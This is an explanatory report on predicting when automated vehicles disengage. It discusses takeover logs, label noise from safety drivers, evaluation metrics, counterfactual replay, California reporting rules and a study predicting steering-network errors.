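# Predicting disengagements of automated vehicles from test-fleet and takeover logs

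## Disengagements and the task of predicting them

A disengagement occurs when automated control ends while a vehicle is driving, either because the system switches itself off and hands the car back or because a human takes over. Test vehicles and some production cars record the seconds before each disengagement. Researchers and manufacturers use these logs to train *failure predictors*, which are models that output the probability that a car's driving policy is about to fail or that a human is about to switch it off. The driving policy is the software that turns sensor input into planned motion or into steering and speed commands.

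On one of BMW's test drives around Munich, a development car was driving itself towards an intersection with traffic lights. A safety driver, trained to supervise the test vehicle and intervene when its driving seemed unsafe, sat at the wheel. Another car cut in from the right at the last second, and automated control ended, which is called a disengagement. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, shows the front-camera images from the final three seconds but does not say whether the driver or the car's own safety system ended the automated drive. The car also logged its speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, rate of turn and planned path ten times a second.

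At 50 km/h a car covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds. With that much warning, an attentive safety driver could have put a foot over the brake and slowed down well before the crossing. Someone who had stopped watching the road might have needed longer. Kuhn cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which inattentive drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain full control, and drivers who expected the disengagement did so faster. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites Eriksson and Stanton, who found that non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds and argued that researchers should report the full distribution rather than a single summary figure.

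In the Munich example, however, the intruding car appears in Kuhn's processed images only in about the last two seconds. A warning ten seconds ahead would probably have had to be based on the intersection alone.

### Who ends automated control, and why

Kuhn divides disengagements by their trigger. In an automatic disengagement, the car's safety software detects that a requirement no longer holds, for example because another vehicle is too close, the sensor data are too poor or the system is too unsure of the objects it has detected. In a manual disengagement, the human judges the driving unsafe although the software would have continued. Kuhn considers manual disengagements more safety-critical because the system missed the problem. He trains his predictors on both types under the single label "failure", although he acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash. A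 drawback of combining them is that a predictor can score well on automatic disengagements by learning the rules engineers wrote, while manual ones depend on what a person saw and feared.

California long used a similar two-part definition. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a deactivation that occurred either when the technology detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. New rules replaced these reports on April 28, 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires regular reports on system failures, braking events, miles travelled and immobilised vehicles, according to its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a takeover belongs in the system-failure reports only if the test driver was responding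 to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. A predictor trained on the older, wider category therefore has a different target from one trained on the new category.

The kind of supervision matters as much as the trigger. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving, and the human only has to respond when the car signals for help. At Level 4, the car needs no human within a defined area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Test fleets aim for Level 3 or above but keep a supervisor on board. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires that a test driver sit in the driver's seat, monitor both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately.

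Ordinary drivers supervise production Level 2 cars, and they take over for many reasons unrelated to failure. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, each recorded in a 20-second clip centered on the disengagement. They excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and those whose context was unclear. That left 6,206, or 38%, in which the car continued to keep its lane or follow the vehicle ahead.

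Even these disengagements may not indicate a fault. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described taking control before a manoeuvre had begun because they were uncomfortable or distrusted the automation. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. One driver said he pressed the accelerator himself to make a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic because he did not want to find out how the car would handle it. The log shows a takeover, but nobody knows whether the policy would have failed.

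Driver-readiness models address a related problem: whether the human is fit to resume control. They estimate this from signs such as gaze, heart rate or whether the person looks around after an alert. A complete warning system would need to predict both readiness and disengagements, since early notice does little for a driver who is asleep. But even a perfect readiness model may contain no information about the driving policy. The rest of this report is about predicting disengagements.

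### The task, stated formally

Let $o_{\le t}$ stand for everything the recorder has observed up to time $t$, while automated control is still on. A failure predictor estimates

$$p_t = P(\text{disengagement in } [t,\,t+h] \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where $h$ is the prediction horizon, usually a few seconds. The system warns when $p_t$ rises above a chosen threshold. The horizon is not the same as the lead time, which is the time between a warning and the disengagement it warns of. A predictor with a ten-second horizon that reacts only in the last half second still counts as correct on the windows it flags, and it is nearly useless to a driver.

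To train such a model, researchers cut the logs into short windows and label each one by what came next. The observations in a window may include:

- camera images, which are rich in detail but poor in the dark or in heavy rain;
- lidar scans, which measure distances with laser beams and give a cloud of points in three dimensions;
- vehicle state, meaning measured motion such as speed, steering angle, acceleration and turning rate;
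- the planned path, a series of points that the policy intends to drive through.

The planned path can reveal a problem before the car's motion does. In Kuhn's example, a car drives straight towards an obstacle while its planner picks a different way round at each of four successive moments. The car's speed and steering look normal, but its plans are already inconsistent. A *black-box predictor* uses only the driving policy's inputs and outputs, such as the planned path, and the car's motion, not the policy's internal computations.

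A disengagement predictor usually outputs one number between 0 and 1. *LaND* (2020), a system that learns to navigate from its own disengagements, instead takes the current image and a sequence of possible future actions and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each step. Because these probabilities depend on the actions, a planner can use them to compare candidate manoeuvres.

Input that satisfies the condition $o_{\le t}$ can still reveal the disengagement to be predicted, a problem called *label leakage*. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system registered the disengagement. A window that ends just before the logged time may therefore include the driver already braking. To prevent this, *BATON* (2026), a benchmark built from everyday driving, withholds the driver's pedal and steering signals in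 its anticipation task and ends each positive window at least one second before the driver's first action.

### The networks involved

An end-to-end steering network is a single neural network that takes camera images as input and outputs a steering angle. During training, an algorithm compares the network's angle for each recorded image with the angle the human driver chose, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. The network has no separate modules for finding lanes or planning a path, so the cause of bad steering is hard to trace. In research on disengagements, such a network may be the driving policy under study, or researchers may compare its output with another policy's as a check.

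Most networks that process images are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of numbers, called kernels, across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches the kernel. A 4-by-4 kernel moved across a 9-by-7 pixel image produces a 6-by-4 map of these matches. Early layers typically respond to edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Training sets the numbers in the kernels, so nobody has to specify what a traffic light looks like. The final layers turn the maps into one raw score per class, here "failure" and "success".

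A single image gives little information about whether a gap is closing. To process sequences, many predictors use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads its input one time step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Learned gates control how much of the memory to keep, what to add and how much to pass on. An LSTM can respond to a speed that has been falling for three seconds, even if no single reading is unusual. In *LaND*, a CNN condenses the image into the LSTM's starting memory, and the LSTM then steps through the future actions.

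The last operation is the softmax, which turns raw scores $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{fail}}}}{e^{z_{\text{fail}}}+e^{z_{\text{success}}}}.$$

With raw scores of 2 for failure and 0 for success, the softmax score for failure is 0.88. Kuhn uses this score as a probability, but he also notes that softmax scores do not reflect actual probability estimates. Training pushes the score of the right answer towards 1, which encourages overconfidence. A score of 0.88 means an 88% chance only if about 88 in 100 windows with that score precede a disengagement, and this has to be checked against outcomes.

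### Counting hits and false alarms

In an invented example, a car drives for just under 17 minutes, with one disengagement at the end. A predictor with a ten-second horizon makes ten estimates a second. That gives 10,000 windows, of which the last 100 fall within ten seconds of the disengagement.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Disengagement within 10 s | 80 | 20 | 100 |
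| No disengagement within 10 s | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of failure windows that drew a warning, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of uneventful windows that drew one, here 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. Precision, the share of warnings that were right, is only 80 out of 1,070, or 7.5%, even though the other two rates look respectable. The driver would see the warning light on for eight of the last ten seconds before the failure, and for another 99 seconds during the drive when no failure is imminent.

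Precision is so low because only 1% of all windows are followed by a disengagement, a share called the base rate. If the same predictor were tested on 100 failure windows and only 100 uneventful ones, it would still catch 80 failures but raise only 10 false alarms, so its precision would rise to 89% with no change to the model. Accuracy, by contrast, undervalues the predictor. On the full drive it is right 89.9% of the time, while a predictor that never warns is right 99% of the time.

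Each of these figures applies to a single threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The area under it, the AUC (or AUROC), equals the probability that the predictor scores a random failure window above a random uneventful one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But when failures are rare, a predictor with a high AUC can still raise so many false alarms that drivers would learn to ignore its warnings.

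The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does reflect that problem. A predictor with no information scores about the base rate, which is 0.01 on the full drive above and 0.5 on the balanced test. An AUPRC of 0.3 would therefore be much better than guessing on the full drive but worse than guessing on the balanced test. The base rate also grows with the horizon, roughly in proportion while disengagements are rare, so AUPRC figures for different horizons are not directly comparable either.

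Training has the same problem as testing. Kuhn drew as many uneventful sequences as failures, and *LaND* fills half of each training batch with sequences that end in a disengagement. This balancing helps a network learn from rare events, but it inflates the probabilities the network predicts. A score of 0.9 that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced mix means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

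In the invented drive, all 80 correct warnings belong to a single disengagement. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so thousands of them may contain only a few independent events. *BATON* therefore reports AUPRC for whole events as well as for single windows.

### Weak policies and hard scenes

None of these measures shows what a predictor has learned. In Technical University of Munich's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), a press release about the BMW work, research leader Eckehard Steinbach claims that the system "knows when and where the cars have weaknesses". He may be right, but a predictor trained on such logs may instead have learned that busy intersections are difficult, as they would be for any driving policy and for most people.

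Scene difficulty is the part of failure risk that any competent driver or policy would face in a situation. Policy weakness is the part specific to one driving policy, which another policy would not show in the same scene. At the Munich intersection, an early warning could have come from the general fact that cars cut in at crossings or from a record of this particular software reacting late when they do. Predictors based on either could have the same AUC but would have different uses. A map of hard scenes should remain valid after a software update and might apply to another manufacturer's car. Engineers could use knowledge of one policy's weaknesses to decide what to repair, but that knowledge would go out of date once they had made the repairs.

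## What a disengagement record says about failure

A predictor can learn where a driving policy is weak only from examples of that policy failing. The logs record automated control ending, which is slightly different. Kuhn equates the two because it is hard to say when a whole car has failed. Engineers can check an object detector's output against a correct answer, but they have no such answer for a drive through Munich. A crash or a broken traffic rule proves that the car failed, but Kuhn points out that it had probably stopped driving safely some time before. Crashes on supervised test drives are also too rare to train on, so he uses disengagements as the closest substitute.

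He defends these labels mainly on practical grounds. Labelling data by hand is slow and expensive, whereas a test car already needs a safety driver, so every intervention labels a scene as a failure at no extra cost. Manual interventions also capture failures that the system missed, including those where the software was confident but wrong. A car without a safety driver would have to recognise such situations itself.

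This is a good reason to collect the labels, but it leaves open how many of them are correct.

### Early, late and missing interventions

Suppose a car will run wide in a bend at second 60 of a recording unless the driver takes over first. A cautious safety driver takes over at second 54. With a ten-second horizon, the windows from second 44 to second 54 become failure windows, although the first is 16 seconds before the failure. A slower driver takes over at second 61, when the car has already crossed the line. The failure windows then run from second 51 to second 61, and the last ones include the failure itself. A predictor trained on the slower driver's records may learn to recognise failures that have already begun.

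A takeover unrelated to any failure, such as one at the end of a test, can look the same in the log as one prompted by a failure.

Even a well-timed intervention prevents us from observing what would have happened next. Statisticians call an observation *censored* if it stops before the event of interest could occur. When the cautious driver takes over at second 54, we know that the car had not run wide by then, but not what it would have done by second 60. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial early. The standard remedy assumes that those who left would have fared like those who stayed. That assumption fits takeovers poorly because drivers tend to intervene where they expect trouble. Wang and Zhou therefore warn that their records do not show how a conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on.

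The opposite error occurs when nobody notices a failure and the log records it as a success. Kuhn assumes that safety drivers detect unsafe situations before they have significant consequences. This is plausible for near-crashes, but less so when a car misreads a speed limit on an empty road. He also cites research in which drivers' vigilance fell steadily over longer automated drives. Two nearly identical scenes could therefore get opposite labels because one occurred in the first hour of a shift and the other in the fourth.

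### What a little caution does to the labels

In another invented example, a fleet records 1,000 separate windows. In 10 of them, the policy would fail if nobody intervened. The supervisors step in during 9 of those 10, and also during 2% of the other 990, which adds about 20 unnecessary takeovers.

| | Would fail | Would not fail | Total |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Supervisor takes over | 9 | 20 | 29 |
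| Supervisor lets the car drive on | 1 | 970 | 971 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The log now has 29 windows labelled as failures, of which only 9, or 31%, are real failures. One of the 971 windows labelled as successes is actually a failure.

To see where the errors come from, let $\pi$ be the share of windows that would end in failure, $r$ the share of those at which supervisors step in, and $c$ the share of harmless windows at which they step in. Then

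$$\text{share of failure labels that are real} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + c(1-\pi)}.$$

If supervisors caught every failure instead of nine in ten, the share of labels that are real would rise only from 31% to 34%. The rate at which they step in during harmless windows matters far more. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, 65% of the labels would be real, and at 5% only 15% would be. This share also falls as the policy improves, because fewer windows would end in failure. If only 1 window in 1,000 would, and supervisors still stepped in at 2% of harmless windows, about 4% of the labels would be real.

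The noise affects testing too. A perfect predictor would score the 10 real failures at 1 and everything else at 0. Tested against the labels in the table, it would appear to miss 20 of the 29 failures, and its AUC would be about 0.65. A predictor with an AUC of 0.8 on the same labels would have to be predicting some of the supervisors' caution as well as real failures.

All this does less damage if supervisors are equally cautious everywhere. In a scene where the policy would fail with probability $p$, the probability of a takeover is

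$$c + (r-c)\,p.$$

The probability of a takeover rises with the probability of failure, $p$, as long as supervisors are more likely to step in at a failure than in a harmless window. A predictor that has learned the probability of a takeover will therefore still rank the most failure-prone scenes highest, even though its probabilities are wrong as estimates of failure.

The ranking can be wrong if supervisors are more cautious in some scenes than in others. Suppose the policy would fail in 1% of windows on a quiet motorway, and supervisors step in needlessly in 0.5% of the other windows. Outside a school, the policy would fail in only 0.5% of windows, but supervisors step in needlessly in 5% of the others. In both places they catch nine failures in ten. A predictor that has learned these labels perfectly gives the motorway a probability of 1.4% and the school 5.4%, which reverses the order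 of the real risks. It would still score very well on held-out takeovers, but it would have learned what makes supervisors nervous, which is different from the policy's weakness and not quite the same as the difficulty of the scene.

### Why people take over

How much of this noise real logs contain depends on why people take over. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers in cars from 22 brands. Wang and Zhou's 16,446 clips are a later, larger release of the same collection. Each car carried a small camera unit behind the windscreen that ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In about 63% of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove.

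To find takeovers, the researchers searched the logs for moments when assistance had been on for at least one second and then stayed off for at least one second. They ignored the reason at this stage, and *BATON* likewise counts every switch from assisted to manual driving. They then looked for the first control the driver used, from 0.2 seconds before the switch to 0.5 seconds after it. The brake came first in 39.6% of takeovers, steering in 25.3% and the accelerator in 13.5%, while several controls registered together in 7.9%. In the other 13.7%, they found no driver input and concluded that the system had switched itself off. That share may be too high. Wang and Zhou note of the later release that a driver can also cancel assistance with a button or stalk, which leaves no trace in the pedal or steering signals.

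The researchers also used a cascade of rules to sort the takeovers by intent. They labelled a takeover as planned if it showed signs of a plan, such as a turn signal, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light, and as forced otherwise. Four experts then watched 500 of the clips and agreed with the rules on 84%. Of the takeovers labelled forced, the experts accepted 77.1% and considered the rest planned. Most of the disagreements concerned ambiguous cases, such as a lane change that might have been a reaction to traffic. The rules rely partly on what the driver did after taking over, which is legitimate for labelling, but a predictor will never have that information in time.

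For the later release, reviewers examined the clips by scenario:

| Scenario | Clips | Share |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Continued lane keeping or following | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping at a light, sign or line | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60% of the takeovers therefore belong to a turn, a stop or a lane change. A predictor could anticipate many of these from the driver's route, without any information about how well the car drives. Human review does not remove the ambiguity either. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals on 79.4% of clips. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53.

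Very few of the takeovers were close calls. Wang and colleagues call a clip safety-critical if the time to collision is below 3 seconds or the headway is below 0.8 seconds. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed, and headway is how long the car would take to cover the gap at its current speed. Only 285 clips (1.8%) met either condition. Among the clips where the car was closing on a vehicle that the radar tracked steadily, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds.

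The 1.8% is not a failure rate, because the screen looked only at the vehicle ahead, and the radar detected one in just half of all clips. The screen would have classified a car about to leave the road in a bend as uncritical. Wang and Zhou later used nine indicators, including lane position and sudden steering, and reviewed 749 safety-critical cases from a pool of 5,781 takeovers, about 13%. Several of their thresholds are set to select the most extreme 2% of events. Both shares depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, and neither measures how many cars would have crashed without a takeover.

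The reviewed cases are more informative about causes. Rapid closing on the vehicle ahead was the most common context, at 43%, followed by sharp curves at 16%, a large or very close vehicle alongside at 14%, and sudden cut-ins at 11%. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. This could be a direct policy weakness, in which the car fails to register what is in front of it. Wang and Zhou do not blame any particular sensor or controller, because they could not see which target the manufacturer's system had selected.

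Wang and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have anticipated the critical takeovers. For each of the 285, they gave a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, three frames from the last five seconds before the takeover, along with the distance and speed readings. The model found a usable visual cue at least three seconds ahead in 59.3% of cases. The cues included red lights and the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, which drivers routinely see without taking over. Because the model examined only clips that ended in a critical takeover, the result doesn't show how many false alarms the same cues would raise.

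Smaller studies suggest that causes differ between systems. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) compared Cadillac's Super Cruise with Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers who braked at normal motorway speed were often approaching an exit or slower traffic they could foresee. During slow car-following, hard braking by Super Cruise and large steering movements by Autopilot provoked other takeovers, including swerves and evasive manoeuvres. This difference between the systems in the same kind of traffic is some evidence that takeovers contain information about the driving policy as well as the scene.

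Such findings come from few drivers. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes two earlier analyses of driving data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one with 739 takeovers by 16 drivers and the other with 428 disengagements by 14. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) links even small steering and speed changes to Autopilot disengagements, using data from two drivers. In ADAS-TO, ten people account for 40.4% of the clips. If those ten are unusually nervous, a model trained on the data will tend to predict takeovers in situations where most drivers would not take over. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing on drivers who do not appear in the training data.

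All of this evidence comes from assisted cars in everyday use. Test fleets probably have a different mix of causes, because a car built to drive itself makes its own turns and stops at red lights. Kuhn notes that developers usually keep their disengagement recordings private, so outsiders can rarely check this.

### Replaying the drive without the takeover

A developer who has both the recordings and the software can try to find out what the car would have done if the human had not taken over. In *counterfactual replay*, engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator, place the car where it was at the takeover, and let the driving policy continue. They keep the takeover's failure label if the simulated car hits something, leaves its lane or breaks a rule, and can relabel the takeover as unnecessary if the car drives on safely.

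Imperfect replay can still help. If it gave the right answer nine times out of ten for the 29 takeovers in the worked example, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 real failures and wrongly confirm 2 of the 20 harmless takeovers as failures. The share of failure labels that are real would rise from 31% to 80%. The one failure that the supervisor missed would stay in the log as a success unless the engineers also searched the uneventful driving.

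The main difficulty is predicting how other road users would have behaved. The simplest replay keeps them on their recorded paths, but after the takeover they were reacting to a human driver. If the safety driver braked and the car behind braked in response, the replay will show that car braking even if the simulated car does not. If the simulated car brakes where the human did not, the car behind will drive into it. The replay can therefore show crashes that would not have happened and miss ones that would have, and the errors grow with every second of simulation.

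Engineers can instead simulate the other road users with behaviour models that react to the simulated car, but the result then depends on those models. If the simulated drivers always brake promptly and leave room, many real failures will look harmless.

Once the simulated car leaves its recorded path in a replay, the recorded camera images no longer match its view, and someone has to generate new ones. Feeding the planner a list of the objects around the car is easier, but this skips the perception software. The replay would then miss the cases in which the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead.

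Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, used this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) to simulate what would have happened if safety drivers had not intervened. Over about 6.1 million miles, mostly with a safety driver on board, it counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones. More than half of the contacts therefore depend on Waymo's simulator, which outsiders cannot run.

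Wang and Zhou take a related approach with public data, but they replace the automation instead of the human. They simulate one second of human-like driving against the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead and compare it with what the assisted car did. The simulation has little time to drift from reality in one second, but they can learn only how the assistance differed from a typical driver, not whether the car would have crashed.

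### What California collects

Official disengagement reports may not make up for the companies' secrecy. The California DMV dropped its reports in April 2026 because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had complained about the burden of reporting routine deactivations. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department agreed and argued that a narrower category would make safety-relevant takeovers easier to see.

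In its explanation, the DMV describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The text of the old regulation covered only technology failures and urgent takeovers. Since the DMV's own descriptions differ, companies probably interpreted the requirement differently too, which would make their counts hard to compare.

The new focus on system failures in principle removes many of the cautious takeovers that spoil the labels in the worked example, but the company still has to decide which takeovers qualify, using the same censored record as everyone else. It is also unclear whether bad judgement counts as a system failure. A policy that detects every car correctly and then pulls into too small a gap may be working as designed, so a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

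Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that what a company must report depends on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. For example, reports of immobilised vehicles apply only to driverless operation. The DMV expects operational data monthly or quarterly, depending on the requirement. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others follow over the coming months. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the rules cover vehicles designed for Level 3 or above, so they exclude Level 2 cars like those in ADAS-TO.

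The most advanced fleets will also stop producing takeover labels. A company testing light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can begin driverless testing. Once driverless testing begins, nobody in the car takes over, and the remaining labels are mostly hard braking, immobilisations and collisions.

Developers could not train a predictor that works from sensor data on either the old reports or the new ones. Training requires camera images, vehicle state or planned paths from the seconds before each event, with timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second. It also requires many windows of uneventful driving by the same cars running the same software, for comparison. A count of system failures and a total of miles driven provide neither, but they do give a rough failure rate per mile. A developer could use that rate to check whether a predictor trained on balanced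 data raises far more warnings than the fleet has failures.

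## Predicting when a steering network departs from a reference driver

Researchers without access to a company's disengagement recordings can create their own failure data by running a steering network on recordings of a human driver and marking the moments when its output differs from the human's steering. The network never controls the car, so nobody has to take over from it, and even an uneventful drive yields several labels a second. When engineers change the network, they can run the new version on the old recordings to get new labels without another test drive.

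Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used such labels to predict *scene drivability*, their term for how easy a scene is for an automated car to navigate. They stress that drivability depends on the driving system and claim to predict it only for the network they built.

### Labels from a human driver

Their driving network takes four images from a front camera on the car's roof, together with the car's recent speeds and steering-wheel angles. It outputs a speed and a steering-wheel angle for the current moment. The recordings contain four samples per second. At sample $t$, the network has failed if either output is too far from the human's:

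$$g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |A_t-\bar A_t| \ge T_a \ \text{ or } \ |S_t-\bar S_t| \ge T_s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed, $\bar A_t$ and $\bar S_t$ are the network's, and $T_a$ and $T_s$ are the chosen thresholds. The failure predictor has to output whether the network will fail at any sample between now and two seconds from now. That adds eight samples to the current one:

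$$y_t = \max(g_t,\, g_{t+1},\, \dots,\, g_{t+8}).$$

Hecker and colleagues call a scene hazardous if $y_t = 1$ and safe if $y_t = 0$. They trained a separate failure predictor for each of three pairs of thresholds: 5° and 2 km/h, 7° and 3 km/h, and 10° and 5 km/h.

Suppose the network's steering is 6° off at a single sample and otherwise matches the human's. That sample makes nine successive starting points hazardous under the strictest pair of thresholds, but none under the other two pairs. One of the nine hazardous labels is for the moment of the error, so a predictor could get it right without giving any warning. Longer errors produce more labels of this kind. The published results do not separate errors already under way from those still to come, so it is unclear how much of the two seconds of warning the predictor provides.

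Hecker and colleagues divided around 150,000 sequences from a camera-equipped car in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part, then ran it on the second and trained the failure predictor on the errors it made there. They tested both on the third part. The failure predictor needed its own data because the driving network had been fitted to the first part. The network's errors there would be unrealistically small, and a predictor trained on them would learn to predict too few failures.

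Hecker and colleagues do not describe how they assigned drives to the three parts. If sequences from the same street ended up in more than one part, the failure predictor may have scored well partly by recognising places.

The failure predictor has almost the same structure as the driving network. Four copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, process the current image and three earlier ones. The copies share their weights, which start from values learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three separate LSTMs then process the image features, the speeds and the steering angles, each over about a second. The last layers combine the results into two scores, one for safe and one for hazardous. The driving network's last layers output a speed and a steering angle instead.

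The driving network was reasonably good for its time. Its steering differed from the human's by 3.66° on average, compared with 4.15° for an earlier camera-based model by Kim and Canny, and its speed differed by an average of 0.15 m/s, or about 0.5 km/h. Most of the failures were probably steering errors, because the average steering error is almost three quarters of the strictest threshold, while the average speed error is only about a quarter. Speed is also easy to predict for a network that receives the human's last recorded speed. Repeating that speed would be wrong by 5 km/h only if the human changed speed at about 5.6 m/s², a rate that counts as very hard braking.

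### Handing the riskiest scenes to a human

To test the failure predictor, Hecker and colleagues ranked the test scenes by predicted risk, counted the riskiest share as driven by a human, and calculated how many failures remained. They compared this with handing control to the human at regular intervals for the same total time, which should remove failures only in proportion to that time, so 10% manual driving would remove about 10% of failures.

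Hecker and colleagues also tried handing over the scenes in which the driving network was most uncertain. They measured uncertainty with *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. If dropout stays on after training, the network's output varies slightly each time it processes the same image, and a wider spread of outputs indicates more uncertainty. The trained failure predictor removed more failures than this method at all three pairs of thresholds, although the comparison is shown only as curves. They attribute the advantage to training the predictor specifically for the task. The predictor was also trained on another 50,000 sequences that the driving network never used. They did not test whether training the driving network on those sequences too would have reduced its errors.

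The headline results are percentages of "safety gain" over regular hand-overs. Hecker and colleagues give no formula for this gain, and the most obvious reading is impossible. With the loosest thresholds and 40% manual driving, the gain is 349.9%. If this meant that the predictor removed 349.9% more failures than regular hand-overs, which remove about 40%, it would have removed 180% of all failures. The figures make sense if the gain compares the failures that remain:

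$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{failures left by regular hand-overs}}{\text{failures left by the predictor}} - 1.$$

Regular hand-overs would then leave 60% of failures unprevented, and using the predictor would leave about 13%. Under this interpretation, the gain is also the increase in the average time between failures. The last column below shows the results of applying the same formula to the published gains.

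| Manual driving | Thresholds | Published safety gain | Failures left by regular hand-overs | Failures left by the predictor (implied) |
| ---: | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10% | 5°, 2 km/h | +6.9% | 90% | 84% |
| 10% | 10°, 5 km/h | +52.5% | 90% | 59% |
| 25% | 5°, 2 km/h | +19.0% | 75% | 63% |
| 25% | 10°, 5 km/h | +153.7% | 75% | 30% |

With the loosest thresholds, the riskiest quarter of scenes therefore contained about 70% of the failures, which is good evidence that the network's departures from the human driver are predictable. With the strictest thresholds, it contained only 37%.

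Hecker and colleagues suspect that small irregularities in the recorded steering and speed have too much influence on the strictest labels. The base rate of hazardous scenes may also contribute. With 10% manual driving, a perfect predictor could remove all the failures if a tenth of scenes were hazardous, but only a fifth of them if half were, for a safety gain of 12.5%. Since the base rates are not published, the rise in safety gain from the strictest to the loosest thresholds does not necessarily mean that the predictor became more accurate.

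The test also assumes that the human takes and returns control instantly, even if the riskiest scenes are scattered across the drives. It ranks all the test scenes before choosing which to hand over, whereas a real car would have to set a threshold in advance. Two seconds is also close to the fastest non-urgent takeover that Eriksson and Stanton measured. Finally, the human driver cannot fail this test, because failure is defined as departing from what the human did.

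### When a difference is not a failure

If the human driver turns right at a junction and the network steers straight ahead, the case is labelled "hazardous" even when both choices are safe. Hecker and colleagues did not give their network the car's intended route. They found that it was especially likely to fail at intersections, and they acknowledge that this was largely due to the missing route. A predictor trained on these labels will learn to warn at junctions, even if the only problem is the lack of a route that a navigation system would supply. Hecker and colleagues had already built a driving model with a route planner in separate work, and they planned to combine it with failure prediction.

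Unknown routes do not explain all the errors. The network also failed more often in sharp corners, in congested traffic and in urban areas with many pedestrians, where a simple camera-based system could plausibly struggle. However, Hecker and colleagues did not train a failure predictor with the intersections removed, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain comes from unknown routes.

The failure predictor may even have had indirect access to the route, because its inputs include the human's recent speeds and steering angles. A driver who is about to turn slows down and begins to move the wheel. The predictor could learn that an error usually follows, since the driving network predicts that the car will go straight. If the network were driving, the speeds and angles would come from its own driving and would not show what a human was about to do. This form of label leakage could make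 the predictor look better in the test than it would be on the road.

Small differences in speed cause similar problems away from junctions. A human who drives at 50 km/h on an open road might be equally safe at 47, but a network that chose 47 would fail at the two stricter pairs of thresholds. Unsafe driving can also be labelled "safe" if the human follows the car ahead too closely and the network would do the same.

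The thresholds are the same at every speed, although the danger of a steering error depends on speed. If a car has a 15:1 steering ratio and axles 2.8 metres apart, a 4° error at the steering wheel lasting two seconds moves it sideways by about 0.2 metres at 30 km/h and 3.7 metres, roughly the width of a motorway lane, at 120 km/h. This simple geometric estimate ignores tyre slip, which would reduce the drift at high speed but still leave it much larger than at low speed. Both errors count as safe even under the strictest threshold of 5°.

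The recordings cannot show whether the network would have corrected the error in time, because every image and speed it receives comes from a car that the human has kept on course. If the network were driving, a small error would change the car's position and therefore the next image. The network might then steer back, or it might drift further into a situation that the human never encountered. Counterfactual replay needs a simulator to determine which would happen. Hecker and colleagues avoid the simulator, but their labels cover only the network's immediate response to situations that a human driver got into.

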